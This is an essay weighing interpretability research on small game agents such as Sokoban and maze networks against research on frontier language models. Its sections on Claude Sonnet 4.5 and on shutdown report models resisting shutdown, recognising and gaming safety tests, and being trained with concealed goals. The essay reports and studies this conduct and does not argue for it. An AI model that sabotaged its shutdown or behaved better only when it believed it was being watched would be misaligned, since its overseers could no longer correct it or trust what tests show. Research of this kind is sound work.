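4. Develop a method that detects mesa-optimisers automatically and works out their goals.
5. Change the goals, or the planning procedure, to bring them into line with human values.

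In the first step, the researchers know the agent's goal because they put it there, unlike the goal of an ordinary game agent. The weakness of this approach is that a probe that finds a neatly planted reward may miss one that training has spread untidily across the network. Garriga-Alonso had already run into this problem with his first toy networks, where it was very easy to find how the planning worked, and he came to think them unrealistic.

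Sokoban belongs to the second step. Garriga-Alonso guessed that a planning network would hold several candidate plans, each with an evaluation of how well it served the objective, and that probes could detect both. At the time of the talk he was trying to reproduce DeepMind's 2019 agent, which solved more levels when it had extra time to compute. FAR AI trained its version for 2 billion steps and released it as a *model organism*, a network that people study because it has a manageable form of a property they fear in other systems. Garriga-Alonso has since left this line of work, and argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that developers are largely getting AI systems to do what people intend.

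The Sokoban network soon provided an example of a detector failing. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to find the value of each plan, and it found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by comparing the values of several plans, though it might use some other standard. In 2025, after reading the network's weights, several of the same researchers argued that it did contain something like a value function, in a form the probe had not been designed to find. If the network had been too large to examine in any other way, the first conclusion might have stood. In a recent talk, Taufeeque and colleagues suggested using the network to test automated interpretability, since people have already worked out by hand much of how it works.

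Passing such a test would be a minimum qualification. A probe that finds the plan in a Sokoban network, where each position in a channel corresponds to a square on the board, may find nothing in a language model, which has no such layout. A method might also fail the test for reasons unrelated to goals, such as being designed for sequences of words when the small network processes images. The argument works only when the small network is difficult to interpret in the same way as the large one. Hidden or scattered representations of value would probably be a problem in both, while the peculiarities of a game's graphics would be a problem only in the small one.

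Some supporters make the more hopeful claim that small networks are good for inventing methods as well as testing them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give this as their first reason for studying mazes. Jenner thought one technique from the chess project would be useful beyond chess. His team discarded every puzzle that a much weaker network could also solve, leaving the positions where Leela was doing something the weaker network could not. This immediately made the results clearer. A researcher could use a small language model to select prompts for a larger one in the same way.

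The main historical test of this claim is steering. Mini and colleagues conjectured that their method of subtracting a "cheese vector" would also work on the values of language models. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later study, credits the maze project with leading to the discovery that steering works on language models. This supports the case for small agents only if the maze project contributed something that researchers would not soon have found by working on language models directly.

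### Reinforcement learning in advanced AI

Around the start of 2023, Nanda expected advanced AI to involve a good deal of reinforcement learning, so he wanted more work on agents. He was concerned about systems that learn to seek power or deceive people. Much of the alignment work on these dangers was speculative or limited to behaviour, and he wanted to ground it in what happens inside a network. The basic questions to start with included whether an agent learns a model of its environment or a large set of rules of thumb, and how it discovers a plan whose first step is useful only if it gets the next few steps right.

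He had no doubt that answers would be important but was much less sure that anyone could get them, and he expected networks trained by reinforcement learning to be harder to reverse-engineer than others. One difficulty is that an agent's training data depend on how it acts, so they keep changing. Whether a move is worth making also depends on what the agent will do afterwards, which training changes too.

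His forecast has come true, since developers now routinely train frontier language models in this way. Bush and colleagues compare their Sokoban agent, which forms a plan, finds a fault in it and revises it, with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model that learned through reinforcement learning to correct itself in the middle of its written reasoning. They offer the resemblance as a reason to study how such abilities arise in agents generally. However, the comparison is about behaviour and doesn't show that the two networks work alike inside. The Sokoban agent revises a route in its activations, while DeepSeek-R1 writes out its corrections in words.

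The same development also weakens the case for small agents. In early 2023, a researcher who wanted to study what intensive reinforcement learning does to a network would naturally have chosen a game-playing agent. Now some language models are trained this way too, and they are the systems people use. Supporters of studying small agents therefore have to argue that this kind of training has similar effects in small and large networks, rather than that advanced AI will be trained this way.

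That is in tension with Garriga-Alonso's reason for choosing small agents. His argument is stronger because a Sokoban agent, unlike a language model, has been shaped purely by reward, whereas Nanda's is stronger the more the two systems have in common. Both can be right if reinforcement learning produces the same kind of goals in each system and the language model's earlier training merely makes them harder to see. But if learning from human text changes which goals form, an agent trained from scratch may be a poor guide to the goals of a language model.

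An experiment on Nanda's list could help separate these possibilities. A researcher takes an agent trained by reinforcement learning, trains a second network only to copy its outputs, and compares the internals of the two. Nanda guessed that the main circuits would be similar, but that the original would also carry "vestigial organs", leftovers useful early in training. If he is right, the behaviour a network has to produce matters most, and training by pure reward is less special than advocates of small agents suppose. It would also mean that a language model could acquire the machinery of planning by imitating people who plan, before it had received any reward.

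## The case for studying frontier language models

At the start of 2023, Neel Nanda was encouraging people to study the internals of game-playing agents. In December 2025, his team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which urges more interpretability researchers to work on safety problems in modern language models. The team was mainly arguing against its own former goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks, but most of its reasons also count against studying small game-playing agents.

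The team's main reason was that language models had changed. According to the team, they now showed hints of scheming, gamed the measures used to reward them (*reward hacking*) and behaved differently when they recognised a test (*evaluation awareness*). Earlier models had shown little of this, so researchers who wanted to study it had needed a stand-in. By 2025 they could study it directly in the systems that caused the concern.

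Researchers could also use frontier models to study what further training adds to a language model. In a project that the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared models before and after they were trained to reason at length. The models' predictions differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the later model goes back to correct itself. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the earlier model continued fairly well. They then had the earlier model write while the later one decided when to backtrack, and this recovered a substantial part of the later model's performance. The training seems to have taught the model largely when to use abilities it already had. If so, a Sokoban network is a poor guide to this kind of training, because it had no earlier abilities to draw on.

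DeepMind's researchers read transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro, one of the company's frontier models. They found some evaluation awareness and odd outbursts of frustration, including "My trust in reality is fading". Outsiders can't read these transcripts, though anyone can download a maze agent.

### North Stars and proxy tasks

The team plans its research around a *North Star*, an intermediate goal that would help the arrival of AGI go well. Nobody can experiment on future systems, so researchers choose a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models. Success at it should indicate progress towards the North Star. If the North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems, the proxy task might be to find a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a current model. A proxy is good enough if succeeding at it would convince the researchers that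 they had come closer to the North Star.

Researchers can start from curiosity instead of a task if they work in a *robustly useful setting*, one that resembles future systems in important ways and looks promising from several points of view. The team's examples include models that reason at length, real cases of deception, and the question of whether models have goals and beliefs. It recommends exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a proxy task that can confirm the findings. It also advises *method minimalism*, which means first trying simple methods such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and building something more complicated only if these fail.

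This advice came out of the team's disappointing work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. These networks break a model's activations down into separate features. The team judged them partly by how accurately the features reproduced the original activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much a better score mattered. The team learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that probes built on a few of these features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda adds that a true finding isn't necessarily useful, so a test should also bear on a problem that matters.

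The same doubt applies to work on small agents. Explaining ten more channels of the Sokoban network would be progress in understanding that network, but showing that it was also progress in understanding Gemini would take a further argument.

The team also wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and it particularly values results that would arrive in time if AGI were only two to five years away. It would favour quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps. This makes it harder to justify starting with small agents, since someone who needed five years to understand planning in games and five more to apply the results to language models would finish just as the ten years ended.

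The team therefore does not count toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, or purpose-built model organisms among its robustly useful settings. They are so artificial, and so far from frontier models, that a researcher may easily be "studying weird quirks that will not generalise". The team thinks some projects of this kind can be great, but that they need an especially convincing North Star and proxy task.

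Some work on small agents could meet that standard. The team believes that most findings about today's models matter more as evidence about which methods work than for their content, since future systems will be different. FAR AI's plan to try out goal detectors on a Sokoban network is also about methods. The team even cites the discovery of a board representation inside a small network trained on Othello moves as an example of what interpretability researchers do well. The FAR AI plan still needs evidence that a detector's success on the Sokoban network predicts its success on a language model.

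### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In August 2025 the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts conceded in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that he could not point to a success story from AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people noticed from the model's behaviour, and the company corrected it by changing the training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody had to look inside the model. Potts still wanted a serious long-term investment in interpretability, but he urged the field to analyse problems that matter instead of toy problems chosen to show off a method.

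DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests dropped to 0%. DeepMind says the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. DeepMind concludes that interpretability researchers had repaired a broken safety test with a simple method and a very incomplete understanding of the model.

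According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the 0% comes from 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit wrongdoing from the model, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any of them, but over 80% of the time its output mentioned that it seemed to be in a test.

Anthropic's researchers made 14 vectors that might represent this awareness. Four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as being tested and the second described it as talking with a user. The other ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, including one for "fake or suspicious content". The researchers then steered the model away from each vector in turn.

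All 14 made the model mention tests less often. The most effective raised the rate of misaligned actions to 8 or 9%, while most of the others produced rates of zero or between 1 and 5%. Ten randomly chosen features produced no misaligned actions, so an arbitrary disturbance was not enough to cause the effect. DeepMind's figure is thus about the largest effect among 14 attempts, and the researchers had tuned the steering strength to make effects as visible as they could without garbling the output. The figure does not measure how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it believed the scenarios were real.

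The effect of steering also depended on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the number of misaligned responses from zero to one or a few, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of them. In a test about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. Even in the original 100 scenarios, the steered model did no worse than Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11%. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained only part of the improvement over earlier models.

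Anthropic also found no evidence that the model wanted to fool its evaluators. It suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. When steered, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading situations, and did not pursue misaligned goals of its own. DeepMind's description of a model choosing the ethical action in order to pass is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

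The meaning of the vectors is also uncertain. Anthropic could not rule out that some of them mix awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, so that removing one removes some of the other. In one case the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it first, and the steering may simply have impaired its thinking. A later experiment in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) supports this caution. Adding features related to flattery raised evaluation awareness in the open model GPT-OSS-20b about as much as adding features related to scheming.

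Steering works better on some models than on others. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes steering models towards awareness of being evaluated and having a judge score how much they talked about it. The score rose by about 0.7 for a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Olmo3 but by only about 0.2 for a 32-billion-parameter version. Another model, Qwen3-32B, returned empty answers at some settings. A model might also notice the steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations, and the best detected 95.5% of cases with no false alarms. The models needed special training to do this, and the training did not make them better at resisting the steering.

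Even so, the case supports the central argument for frontier models. A maze agent cannot recognize a safety test, so nobody could have discovered this problem by studying maze agents. Anthropic learned before release that some of its tests probably made the model look better than it was. The case gives weaker support to simple methods. The researchers investigated evaluation awareness partly because a sparse autoencoder had shown that features for fake and fictional content grew more active during training. This more complex tool helped find the problem, even if a vector from two prompts was enough to act on it.

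### Shutdown and the model's written reasoning

Method minimalism sometimes means not looking inside the model at all. Palisade Research had reported that some models would sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a series of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025) describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model calls a command to fetch each problem. On the third call, it learns that the next one will shut it down, although it hasn't yet submitted any answers. The team counted it as compliant only if it made that next call immediately.

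At first Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the team warned it at the start that it must allow a shutdown, it complied in 84%. The team read what Gemini had written in the remaining runs and found that it was looking for a way to finish the maths, or at least to save its progress. They therefore rewrote the instructions to make clear that shutdown took priority over everything else, and compliance rose to 100%. It stayed there when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under these instructions. In a further experiment, the order to shut down came only after the maths was done, and all three models always obeyed. The team concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour, with no need to assume a drive to survive.

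Frontier models have a practical advantage here, because a chess network doesn't write down its reasons. But the experiment doesn't settle why the models resist shutdown. In 89% of the runs where Gemini had received the warning and still failed to comply, it had considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. DeepMind doesn't claim that its wording would work in other situations, and it doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), a later Palisade study of thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials, also found that wording made a difference. The models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the developer's standing prompt than when it was in the user's message. Some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even under DeepMind's clearer instructions. DeepMind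 could not investigate why, because those models are closed to outsiders.

A commenter on DeepMind's write-up suggested instead that a model may recognise that staying switched on helps with almost any task, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. In that case, a clearer prompt would prevent one harmful result of this reasoning without changing the reasoning itself. A member of the team replied that avoiding shutdown to finish a particular task is different from a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that the experiment gives no evidence of the general tendency. Both explanations predict that the model will obey a clear instruction, so changing the prompt cannot decide between them. Evidence from inside the model might, if researchers had a reliable way to recognise a goal there. Garriga-Alonso turned to small agents to develop such a method.

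### Language models with a goal put there on purpose

Researchers can set up problems with known answers in language models. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking and conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. DeepMind regards this as a good proxy task because it tests whether people can work out what is going on inside a model. However, DeepMind also notes that the teams could search a collection of training documents, a small fraction of which were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a clever text search.

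A contest between human teams is hard to repeat because the participants already know the answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models and had an AI investigate them. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers gave each model its behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

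With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool had another AI write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text. It raised the rate to 58% without looking inside the model. Tools that read or changed activations gave mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse than with conversation alone. Sometimes they helped a great deal. One model was quietly sceptical of AI regulation, and conversation revealed this in only 1 of 16 attempts. A tool that describes activations in words raised that to 14, though two of the tools that needed no access to activations reached 15.

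These models have no goals that arose on their own. Someone chose each behaviour and trained it in directly, which may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops gradually over a long training run. This matters a lot in Sheshadri and colleagues' own results, where success averaged over all the tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest kind of model to 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which kind is most like a future frontier model. Many of the 14 behaviours are also more habits than goals, since a model can always flatter the user without planning to achieve anything.

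A Sokoban agent has the opposite limitation, since any goal it has arose in training but nobody knows beforehand what it is. The ideal test for a goal detector would be a network whose goal arose naturally and is already known, but neither approach provides one.

Purpose-built models may still be a better guide to the future than real ones in some respects. A commenter on DeepMind's statement gave the example of forcing a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is". This can extract secrets from current models, but perhaps only because they don't recognize the trick. The commenter suggested training a model to recognize it, to see whether it still works. One of the statement's authors accepted that a purpose-built model, or "model organism", can test a specific, expected property, but doubted that exploring one freely would reveal much about other systems. By that standard,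 small agents are most useful for answering narrow questions.

### Overfitted proxies and slow science

Any measure can go wrong once people start optimising for it, and DeepMind gives an example that counts against its own approach. A lie detector that reacts only to open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a test made of such cases and miss real strategic deception. The team proposes to keep trying the method on different data and to replace a proxy that no longer tracks the North Star. That works only if researchers can tell when a proxy has stopped tracking it, which is hard when the North Star concerns systems that don't exist yet.

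*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a blog post, similarly complains that research tends to disappear if it improves understanding but not a safety score. It argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying activations, then compete on that score with methods that skip this work. The post's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, which translate a model's activations into readable text. Anthropic warns that the translator might describe things that are not in the activations, and that nobody can trace a given explanation to a particular part of them. A monitor built on it might report thoughts the model never had.

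The post's conclusion that researchers should commit either to understanding or to the score is too stark, because DeepMind also accepts an explanation as a result if it leads to a testable prediction. For instance, a claim about how a model decides to refuse a request should let researchers predict which change to its activations would stop it refusing.

The ten-year limit drew other objections. One critic of the statement asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to say in advance how their theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within a decade. David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) compares interpretability to glassmaking in Venice, where craftsmen around 1600 made spectacles, a very useful product. Galileo ground the same kind of glass into lenses for a telescope and studied the sky with no practical purpose. A reader pointed out that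 Galileo was already deeply involved in the major scientific disputes of his time, and Bau agreed that some questions are more important than others. This brings him closer to DeepMind, which also wants curiosity-driven research to start in a promising area.

The team admits that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and thinks part of the field should pursue it. But it believes curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value justifies, so its argument is about what the next researcher should work on. Arb Research estimates that roughly three times as many researchers worked on reverse engineering as on pragmatic interpretability in 2025, which is consistent with this belief.

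Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao thinks AGI will probably look very different from current models, and wants knowledge that will still apply to it. People who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will fail. Gao also disputes the claim that researchers who pursue complete understanding lack feedback. They can replace everything outside a proposed circuit with average values and check whether the model still performs. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour took more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao and colleagues have since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

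They did so in new language models they had trained to be easy to interpret, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Gao hopes that a fully interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2, and so on. This argument supports starting with small language models, which share their architecture and training on text with the large ones. A defender of Sokoban would need a separate reason to start with a game.

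DeepMind acknowledges that frontier models are hard to study. Most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour it wants to understand, which involves large models, long reasoning and complicated environments. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts may compensate and obscure the effect. Reading the model's reasoning, the easiest method, may also be becoming less reliable. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of tests when asked afterwards, while its successor, Opus 4.6, recognised 45.5%. Yet the share of cases in which the model mentioned unprompted that it was being tested fell from 11% to 2.3%.

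Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested whether current tools can detect when a model recognizes an evaluation without saying so. They trained the language model Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and not to mention evaluation in its written reasoning. The symbol gave them a label for each prompt. They then tried to predict it using ten probes, 22 measures from a method that translates activations into likely words, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations, but none did so reliably.

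The label is imperfect because the model responded mainly to exam-like questions. When the prompt gave no hint about whether it was being evaluated, the model added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on a multiple-choice knowledge test but only 5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Even so, these obvious cues should have made detection easier. Donnelly and colleagues could measure the failure only because they had built a model organism, a setting that DeepMind does not include in its default list.

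## The streetlight objection and whom it applies to

The *streetlight effect* is choosing what to study because it is easy to study rather than because the answer is likely to be there. The name comes from an old joke in which a policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight and asks whether he is sure he lost them there. The man says no, he lost them in the park, but "this is where the light is". John Wentworth (2024) uses the joke in *The Field of AI Alignment* to introduce a complaint about AI safety research.

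The streetlight objection to work on small agents is that researchers study maze and Sokoban agents because they can hope to explain an agent that has one goal, needs few concepts and acts in a world with known rules. On this view, dangerous AI systems would lack these features, so explaining a small agent reveals little about such systems.

### How well the argument holds

Ease of study clearly influenced which networks researchers chose. Garriga-Alonso set language models aside because their goals seemed hard to probe, and Bloom picked training settings that favoured an interpretable network. Supporters of small agents had other reasons too, such as wanting a network shaped by reward alone. But the reason for choosing a network doesn't determine what is inside it, just as someone who searches under a streetlight only because it is bright will still find the keys if they are there. The objection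 therefore depends on how small agents differ from dangerous systems.

Some of the differences are smaller than they look. An agent trained on a single reward may not have a single goal. The maze agent was rewarded only for reaching the cheese, yet both the cheese and the top-right corner influenced its route. Researchers can also know the rules of a game without knowing how the network plays it. And frontier models are now trained partly on tasks with an exact test of success, such as whether a program runs correctly.

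The Sokoban network's small number of concepts is a more serious difference. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, asks whether finding a part of a network that responds to guns would mean that the system is dangerous or only that it can recognise a gun. This ambiguity hardly arises in Sokoban, where an agent has little use for the position of a target except to push a box onto it. A language model needs a concept of deception to summarise a spy novel or spot a fraudulent invoice, as well as to deceive anyone. A detector that looks for goal-related information could therefore work on the Sokoban network and fail on a language model, where the same information serves many purposes.

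How much this matters depends on what a study is meant to show. If a small network learns to plan from reward alone, such learning is possible, whatever happens in larger networks. A failure can also be informative, because a method that can't explain a simple network is unlikely to explain a complicated one. Segerie makes this argument about language models. A well-known study of GPT-2 small explained only why the model preferred one name to another as the next word. In a study of a two-layer model, researchers refined their hypothesis four times and still recovered only 86% of the model's performance. Segerie finds it worrying that such small examples are already so difficult.

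A method's success on a small network is weaker evidence, because the features that made the network easy to interpret may also be why the method worked. This is why Google DeepMind leaves toy models out of its default settings. The objection is right about claims that a method will carry over to frontier models, but it goes too far if people use it to dismiss everything researchers learn from a small agent.

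### When a simple case is justified

Scientists often start with easy cases. Gregor Mendel studied pea traits that came in two clear forms, such as round and wrinkled seeds. Most traits are messier, but his rules of inheritance proved useful far beyond peas because other organisms share much of the underlying mechanism. Starting with a simple case is reasonable if the researcher can explain how it leads to the hard one and could tell if it did not.

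That requires a path based on something that game-playing agents and language models share. A plan to move on to harder games is not enough, because a harder game may just have more objects on the screen. FAR AI's plan to test goal detectors is better in this respect, because a goal scattered across the network could be a problem in a language model too.

The path need not extend all the way to safe AGI. *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* warns that detailed end-to-end plans can produce a strong streetlight effect, because they commit researchers to their current understanding of the problem. A researcher who insisted on a complete plan would tend to choose problems that people already know how to describe. It seems more reasonable to ask researchers to name the next harder case and explain why they expect their method to work on it.

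The work must also be able to fail. One way to ensure this is to let someone else choose the network. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, describes such a test in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. He thought that much of the field's progress came from "streetlight interpretability", often on models and tasks picked to suit the method. He trained two small networks on secret labelling rules and challenged others to recover each rule as a short program.

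The first network classified images of handwritten digits by their distance from one particular picture, calculated by adding up the differences between their pixels. Images very near the picture or very far from it were labeled 1, and those in between 0. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found that the network had detectors for the picture and "anti-detectors" for images unlike it. Casper counted this as a clear success, although a hint he had published let another person find the rule without looking inside the network.

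The second network was a one-layer transformer trained to sort pairs of numbers into two categories, using a rule that arbitrarily mixed powers, square roots and remainders. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network worked but did not recover the rule, and argued that nobody could feasibly do so. The network seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby examples, without computing anything like the rule. Casper accepted the solution with reservations. He warned that researchers who always choose tasks with neat solutions may come to believe that neural networks generally contain neat programs.

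FAR AI chose the network it studied, so part of the streetlight objection applies to its Sokoban work. But success was not guaranteed there either, and part of the network remains unexplained.

A reader of Casper's post defended toy problems on the grounds that they need few resources, isolate one difficulty at a time and let researchers develop immature methods. Researchers can then discard the solutions that don't scale, the reader argued. Casper answered that toy problems, cherry-picking and poor scaling had all helped make the field unproductive. The reader's defence works only if researchers actually discard the solutions that fail, so at some point they have to try them on something larger.

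Setting a date for moving on therefore helps. When a period of exploration ends, Google DeepMind advises researchers to review the project, ideally with someone who isn't working on it. If they still have no task that could confirm their findings, it advises extending the project at most once, for another fixed period. The team's usual two weeks would be too short for a project like Jenner's on chess, but the team accepts longer periods where feedback is slower. FAR AI's programme would benefit from a deadline for trying a language model, because its cycle of toy networks and realistic agents could otherwise go on indefinitely.

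### The same charge against work on language models

Researchers who study frontier models also choose problems on which they can make progress. Google DeepMind thinks that networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. It attributes the field's successes to a focus on the legible part, reports little progress on the rest, and accepts strategies that leave the rest unexplained. It also usually recommends waiting when today's models are very poor stand-ins for a future problem, such as detecting deception in models that might reason in vectors instead of words. These are sensible ways to allocate effort, but if a model's dangerous behaviour came from the messy part, this research could miss it.

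In 2023 Segerie made a similar complaint about induction heads, attention heads that help a language model continue a repeated sequence. He said people studied them because they were easy to study. Ordinary training measurements had already shown the sudden improvement in copying that these heads produce, and interpretability research explained it only afterwards.

Segerie directed his criticism of interpretability at "deep learning models such as GPT-like models" and expressly set small models aside. He called the maze project's technique promising because it might let people find a system's goal and redirect it without first explaining the whole network. He did not know whether it could work reliably against deception.

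Easy subjects can also be useful. Potts credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. That is a benefit for building models, which is a different task from finding out whether a model has a dangerous goal.

Wentworth extends the charge to most of AI safety. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice tries to work out how to get an AI to reveal what it knows even when its outputs or sensors are misleading. She learns why this is hard, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and keeps his funding. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up working on easy problems, whether or not they matter.

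He adds a psychological explanation. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which might make some failures impossible to detect. She sees no way to begin and within seconds turns back to something easier. She then justifies the switch, perhaps by saying that the easier problem is a useful step or that near-term AI systems will solve the harder one.

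Both sides of the dispute over small agents offer reasons like Carol's. Supporters of Sokoban research present it as a step towards detecting goals in larger networks, and Google DeepMind uses current models as stand-ins for future ones. But these reasons can be true even if they are convenient. Wentworth expects people who lose one rationalisation to find another quickly, so nothing researchers say in their own defence could count against his diagnosis. In his essay, he assumes that most of the field is streetlighting and leaves the supporting arguments to other posts. He also concedes that the easy problems might be the right ones.

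The story of Alice and Bob does help explain why interpretability is popular. Other alignment researchers point out that it offers well-scoped projects and quick feedback, which many other directions lack. People with a machine learning background can start easily, academics find the work less strange than much alignment research, and the skills are useful in ordinary engineering jobs. These attractions apply to work on both game agents and language models.

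Quick feedback is convenient, but it also shows researchers when they are wrong. Alice's months of work may have been more important than Bob's, but it would be hard to tell whether another researcher like her was making progress. Wentworth's answer is to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, who he thinks can see how to approach the hard problems. He bases this mainly on his own experience, including with people he met at a conference on alignment theory.

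### Incremental progress and theory

Richard Ngo, who works on a theory of intelligent agency, was the critic of Google DeepMind's statement who invoked Newton and Darwin. He thinks that planning research around impact, comparative advantage and benefits within ten years steers people away from important scientific contributions. In the discussion under the statement, he distinguished engineering that makes models safer from science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and asked for more of the science. He also worried that pragmatic interpretability might mostly produce evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders, although he considered it more principled than much other safety work.

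Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental approaches, so people who think such approaches can succeed should generally favour them. He added that what Ngo calls "engineering" includes much of what most people would call science. Ngo accepted that this kind of work might reduce risk, but thought it would take luck and could also do harm.

Neither argument settles which networks to study. Ngo regards mechanistic interpretability as one of only two areas of AI safety that seem robustly good, but that area includes research on both Sokoban networks and Gemini. A general account of how networks learn to plan might be the kind of science he wants, but explaining one more channel of one Sokoban network would be as incremental as any of Google DeepMind's work.

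Following curiosity doesn't necessarily lead away from the streetlight either. A reader of *In Defense of Curiosity* suggested that Galileo looked at the planets because he could hope for definite answers to questions that people could previously only speculate about. If so, curious researchers are also drawn to problems where they can see a way to make progress.

Some critics make the same objection to theoretical alignment work, including the mathematical study of agents in general. They argue that its models can be precise only because they leave out the architecture, training data and tools of real AI systems. They say the mathematics then makes claims about those systems seem more credible than they should, and theorists have no experiment to show them that they chose the wrong model. One reader of Wentworth's essay made roughly this argument but said they did not fully endorse it.

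Defenders reply that some conceptual questions arise with any architecture. Before looking for deception in a network, for example, a researcher needs to know how deceiving someone differs from merely modelling a person who deceives. That is a good reason to do some theory, but it doesn't show that any particular theory is useful. Small agents have an advantage here, because experiments on them can prove a researcher wrong. After reading the weights, the Sokoban team revised its view of whether the network evaluates plans.

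### Evidence that a programme is streetlighting

A programme's record is better evidence of whether the streetlight objection applies to it than its researchers' motives are. If the researchers published the tasks they gave up on as well as those they explained, others could compare their success on networks they chose with their success on networks someone else chose. A large gap would suggest that the results depended on picking convenient tasks. It would also count against a programme if, after several years, each finished project led only to another network of about the same difficulty.

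A more direct test would check whether success on small agents predicts success on language models. Researchers could take ten goal detectors that run on both kinds of network and rank them by how well they do on small agents, then rank them again on language models with known hidden behaviours, such as the 56 in AuditBench. If the best detectors for small agents did no better than the others on language models, small agents would be a poor basis for choosing a detector, however well researchers understood those agents. The comparison would be imperfect because many of AuditBench's hidden behaviours are habits, not goals.

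The same test applies to Google DeepMind's approach, because it uses today's models to predict which methods will work on later ones. With each new frontier model, researchers can check whether the methods that worked best on its predecessor still work best.

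## How much of a small agent has been understood: Sokoban and chess

The case for small agents assumes that people can understand them. Two of the most thorough attempts to do so have been on a Sokoban agent and the chess network Leela. Researchers have got much further with the Sokoban agent and can describe how it builds and revises a plan. They have good evidence that Leela represents future moves but know little about how it uses them.

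### An agent that does better when it waits

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes by walking into them but can't pull them. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and a single push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and an 8-by-8 playing area.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban. A recurrent network carries some of its activations from one step to the next, which gives it a memory. This one has three layers and runs through them three times before every move. Its training was model-free, meaning that it had no simulator of the game or search procedure. It still solved more levels when the researchers showed it the opening position several times before letting it move. The board stayed the same, so the improvement had to come from the extra computation. Guez and colleagues took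 this as a sign of planning.

FAR AI trained its own copy of the agent, and in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues measured how extra thinking steps affected its performance. Six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, but the rate declined slightly with more than 16. Much of the gain came from levels that a greedy start makes unsolvable. In levels that the agent could solve only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

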